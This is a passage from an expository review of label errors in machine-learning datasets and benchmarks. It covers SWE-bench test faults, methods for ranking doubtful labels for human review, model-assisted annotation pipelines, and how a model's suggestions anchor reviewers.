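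Volkov and colleagues compared their labels with those from four earlier correction projects, but not with the expert judgements that Luccioni and Rolnick collected on more than a quarter of the validation set. These judgements could provide a partial check, but the experts mostly recorded whether the original label was right, so they would still have to name the correct class for many of the mislabelled animals. A stronger test would have experts label a random sample without suggestions, then compare their answers with those of annotators working alone, models working alone, and annotators using models.

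There is better evidence that models alone are not yet good enough to label images. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) found that such models' labels were about 50% to 80% as good as human labels, at as little as a thousandth of the cost. Classifiers trained on the models' labels still reached more than 90% of the performance of those trained on human labels.

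Volkov and colleagues also say that a language model alone outperforms untrained crowd workers. This fits the results for the weasel photographs, where GPT-4o matched the expert 84% of the time and the original labels 70%. But in their results for the full validation set, the original label was acceptable for 91.4% of images with a valid class, compared with 77.6% for GPT-5.4's predictions. The crowd workers had an easier task, since they only confirmed a proposed label, but these figures do not show that the model would have produced a better dataset.

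Suggestions can also steer annotators towards a model's mistakes, a risk that the team acknowledges and the next section examines. In the second pass, an annotator can accept a model's proposed box and label with one click, but giving a different answer takes more work. If annotators accept a wrong suggestion on 500 of the 50,000 images, any model that makes those mistakes will score one percentage point higher. GPT-4o's accuracy on the re-examined images rose from about 34% to 55% after the annotators' second look. Some of that rise surely reflects real corrections, but the study cannot separate them from the effect of steering.

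### Programming tests that reject correct solutions

Test errors also affect models that write software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects. A model receives a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests then check whether the repair is correct. Three software developers reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another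 name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description did not request. In one case, the tests covered three issues but the description covered only one.

The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*. If all 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

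Some models can pass unfair tests because they have memorized the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. Like model B, it got credit for matching the key as well as for doing the task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

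The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the true number of faulty problems could be higher. Checking these problems is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it would miss most tests that let faulty programs pass.

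## Choosing which labels people should check

People can rarely check every label in a large dataset, so some developers use models to choose which labels people review. For example, OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the SWE-bench problems that a model had often failed. The argument for combining human and automated labelling in this way has four premises: models can identify doubtful labels, people and models make mistakes on different items, a model's suggestions do not sway reviewers, and corrected labels make the trained network more reliable.

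### Ranking labels for review

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, tested a way to rank labels in chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a network on the noisy labels and then scored each label:

score = cross-entropy of the recorded label − entropy of the network's prediction.

The cross-entropy is high when the network gives the recorded label a low probability, and the entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. Subtracting the entropy from the cross-entropy moves ambiguous images down the list of labels to check. These images get lower priority because several people may have to look at each one before a majority agrees.

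Suppose two photographs are labelled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.05 for both, so the cross-entropy is 3.0 for each. For the first, it gives "dog" the other 0.95, so the entropy is 0.2 and the score is 2.8. For the second, it splits the 0.95 equally between dog, deer and horse, so the entropy is 1.2 and the score is 1.8. People therefore check the first photograph before the second. With only two classes, subtracting the entropy does not change the order of the labels that the network disagrees with, which may be why doing so helped less on the X-rays.

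Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the reviewers instead of having people relabel images. For the photographs, they used a dataset with about 51 human labels per image and drew each new label at random from that image's labels. If 80% of people had called an image a cat, the simulated reviewer had an 80% chance of doing the same. For the X-rays, they compared noisy labels on 26,684 NIH films with radiologists' later judgements and found that 12.6% of the labels were wrong. The simulated reviewers always labelled clear films correctly, but were correct on doubtful ones only about two-thirds of the time.

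To make 90% of the labels correct, random selection required three times as many new labels as the basic ranking on the X-rays, and 2.5 times as many on the photographs. At best, ranking was four times as effective as random selection. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and reviewers correct every error they see. Checking 1,000 labels at random finds about 100 errors and leaves 9% of the labels wrong. Using a ranking four times as effective to choose the 1,000 labels finds 400 errors and leaves 6% wrong.

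### The error rate of a mixed process

If a developer accepts some labels automatically and sends the rest to people, the overall error rate is

share accepted × error rate of accepted labels + share reviewed × reviewers' error rate.

If 80% of labels are accepted without review and 3% of those are wrong, while people decide the other 20% and get 5% of those wrong, the total error rate is 2.4% + 1%, or 3.4%. Even perfect reviewers would leave 2.4%. Halving the reviewers' error rate lowers the total to 2.9%, while halving the error rate of the accepted labels lowers it to 2.2%.

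If a model's label costs 0.1 cents and a person's costs 10 cents, having the model label 10,000 items and people check the hardest 2,000 costs $210, compared with $1,000 for people to label them all. Because reviewers see the hardest items, their error rate on ordinary items is a poor guide to the 5% error rate used here. Measuring the 3% error rate among accepted labels requires checking a random sample of them.

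### How well models find doubtful labels

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every student reads". Two reviewers trained in logic found wrong translations in 42.5% of the 275 FOLIO items they checked and 42% of the 100 MALLS items. When corrected translations were used as the answer key, the scores of three language models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. On FOLIO, Gemma 4 rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and its lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. The new answer key doesn't account for all of this gain, because the team also corrected the lists of logical symbols it gave the models.

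The team then tested whether Gemma 4 could have guided the review. The model classified each translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and rewrote the incorrect and uncertain ones. A simulated reviewer who never made mistakes checked the uncertain translations first, then those classified as incorrect. With this method, 90% of the translations were correct after the reviewer had checked about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. A reviewer checking the original translations in random order would have had to check 76% of them to reach 90%.

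Good ranking alone cannot explain these results. FOLIO began with 57.5% of its translations correct, so perfectly correcting 20% of the items would raise that to at most 77.5%. Gemma's own rewrites must have added at least 12.5 points on FOLIO and, by the same calculation, 27 points on MALLS. But automatic rewriting also reduced accuracy by up to 5% on 213 translations that were already correct.

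Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that a model's answer matches the key is

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better. This happens when stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones do, which suggests that the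 key is wrong and not just that the question is hard.

Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions, and 81% of these (about 710) were mislabelled or subjective. Only 3% of the roughly 18,000 unflagged questions had the same problems, but that is still about 550, so people who reviewed only the flagged questions would miss more than 40% of the faulty ones. The percentages are also uncertain because GPT-5.4, not a person, decided which questions were faulty, based on the judgements of other strong models. If strong models share a misconception, a correct answer will be flagged and then judged wrong. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for review, not as corrections.

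Missing labels are harder to find than wrong ones. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had annotators search for every pedestrian in 1,497 street photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset. The original labels omitted 228 pedestrians and had inaccurate boxes around another 156. Automatic methods missed up to 44% of such errors under strict criteria, and up to 66% when the team also counted very small figures, mainly because these methods can flag an unlabelled pedestrian only where a detection network has proposed a box.

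Careless review can make a dataset worse. When Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people whether each box contained a pedestrian, the answers introduced more errors than they removed. They got better labels by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and by collecting more answers when people disagreed.

Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking can also miss consistent errors, which a network learns as patterns. They add that random selection can work better if most labels are wrong.

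### Mistakes that people and models share

If people and models make different mistakes, the labels they disagree on are the ones to check. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, had a person and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classify 1,881 messages from online mathematics tutoring. The two disagreed on 501 messages, or 26.6%. A reviewer who did not know which label came from whom sided with Gemini on 53% of these.

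That reviewer judged the person wrong on about 14% of all messages and Gemini wrong on about 12%. The procedure could not have found a message that both got wrong, because it counted every agreement as correct and required the reviewer to choose one of the two labels when they disagreed.

Yi (2026) tests this more directly in *Double Triangle Annotation*. The task was to copy names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories of 1887 to 1906. Two models read each entry, and their answer is accepted if they agree. If they differ, a person sees both answers and decides. A second pair of models and another person do the same work, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

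Yi tested this on a page with about 380 fields, which two people had also transcribed without help from models. The models' word error rates were 8.7% and 4.4% in one pair and 6.9% and 14.1% in the other. If these errors were independent, all four models would be wrong on about 0.004% of fields. Yi uses this figure as an upper limit on the final error rate, which would mean at most about 0.01 errors on the page, but there were two.

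Both errors came from unclear print. One was a faint accent in the name "Douvillé", which the models and the final reviewer missed. The other was a hyphen at a line break in "Taibout", which three models read as "Taitbout" and the fourth as "Taihout". Both readings were wrong, and the person who had to choose between them picked "Taitbout". Two errors in 380 fields is still a very good result, but the calculation greatly understated the risk because it ignored human mistakes and assumed that bad print would mislead each reader independently.

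Yi then used the process to label 13,595 fields, and each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of them. A person checked 60 of the accepted answers at random and found no errors. A random sample of that size would contain no errors one time in 20 even if 4.9% of the accepted answers were wrong. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 checks without an error. Yi had dropped 150 of the 210 columns of text because they had too many fields or the models agreed on too few, so the result applies to the easier columns.

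Some tasks have no single correct answer. In *CALICO*, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two trained experts rate how intimate people's messages to companion chatbots were, and the experts agreed on only 34.8% of the messages. After the team tuned a language model's instructions to one expert's labels, the model matched that expert 75% of the time and the other 41%. On such tasks, a person and a model may disagree without either being wrong.

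### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it with 410 online workers, who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. Their main dataset concerned the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each quotation, and the team kept the themes that at least three chose. The kept themes included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when workers had not seen them, and 81% to 87% when they had.

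This can make a model look much better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when the team scored it against unassisted labels, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. People working alone found 4 quotations in which someone based vaccine decisions on data, and people who saw the suggestions found 19. Some of the extra labels may be improvements, since the task was subjective and nobody established the correct answers. The FOLIO and MALLS corrections avoid this risk because the reviewers did not see answers from the models that were later tested.

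The workers were no faster with suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), by contrast, experts assigned topics to paragraphs 133.5% faster with a model's suggestions, and they tended to agree heavily with the model. Only 44% of the model's topics matched those that experts had chosen without suggestions, so the experts may have saved some of the time by accepting topics they would not have chosen themselves.

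In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers knew the correct answers and wrote the suggestions themselves, including typical model errors, but presented them as the work of AI. People caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's written rules. Reviewers may therefore miss many of the mistakes that developers most need them to catch.

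Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so the results do not show how many errors people missed because of anchoring and how many because the task was difficult. The researchers also varied how much effort it took to disagree. People who had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who favoured it, although fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey.

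Yi showed reviewers two conflicting answers, so there was no single default to accept. Ahtisham and colleagues hid which answer came from a model, so reviewers could not defer to the model. Neither study compared its design with an ordinary single suggestion, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The "Taibout" error also shows that two answers can both be wrong. If reviewers wrote down their own answer before seeing any others, they could avoid being misled, but they would lose much of the time that suggestions are meant to save.

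### From corrected labels to more reliable networks

Bernhardt and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 30% wrong labels, then had their simulated reviewers relabel about a third of the images. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images. "Pretrained" means the network first learned from images without labels.

| Network trained | Network that ranked the labels | Before relabelling | After relabelling | All labels correct |
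|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 64.1% | 68.4% | 73.6% |
| Standard | Pretrained | 64.1% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Pretrained | Standard | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.7% |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 78.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

Relabelling helped every time, and it helped more when the pretrained network selected the images to relabel. But pretraining helped more than relabelling did. The pretrained network was more accurate with 30% wrong labels than the standard network was with none.

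Accuracy can improve without the labels becoming much cleaner. When the team ranked images by how much the network could learn from them, a common method in active learning, accuracy rose to 68.3%, almost the same as with their own ranking. But this method corrected far fewer labels, because the most informative images are often ambiguous and already labeled correctly.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, had GPT-4o label images and text and then estimate the chance that each label was wrong. People relabelled the 10% to 34% of items with the most doubtful labels, depending on the dataset. Networks trained on the result were 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than networks trained only on human labels. With GPT-4o's labels alone, the gap was 2.9 to 10.2 points. The team had people relabel as many items as GPT-4o had mislabelled, a number that a developer would not know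 in advance. They also treated the human labels as correct.

Lin and colleagues found that training can fail badly if it gives too much weight to a few reviewed items. One version of their method chose items for review at random, with higher chances for doubtful ones. When a person reviewed an item that had a 5% chance of review, the method multiplied the difference between the loss on the person's label and the loss on the model's label by 20, to represent similar items that nobody reviewed. This weighting is correct on average but unstable, for the same reason that large importance weights are. On photographs of cars, this version reached 11.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for a version that gave the most doubtful labels a chance of review close to 100%. The second version is more stable but compensates less for errors in labels that nobody checks.

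Correcting test labels can also help developers choose the right network. In one experiment by Bernhardt and colleagues, 40% of the test labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image. A network with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5% on these noisy labels, while a better network with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%. The scores were practically equal after simulated reviewers relabelled the most doubtful tenth of the test set, and the better network led by 0.6 points after they relabelled a fifth. Bernhardt and colleagues advise against using one of the competing networks to rank the labels, because people would then tend to correct labels that differ from that network's predictions and leave errors that lower the other networks' scores.

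Neither Bernhardt and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues measured adversarial error or accuracy under distribution shift after label correction. The regression theory and the experiments on networks that fit label noise suggest that cleaner labels can improve both, but clean labels alone do not make a network robust to attack.

Ranked review finds isolated errors, which a network has to memorise, more easily than clusters of similar ones. It might therefore reduce adversarial error more than ordinary test error. Researchers could test this by training the same network three times, with no labels corrected, with randomly chosen errors corrected, and with the same number of errors corrected in ranked order. They could then compare ordinary accuracy, accuracy under shift and adversarial error.
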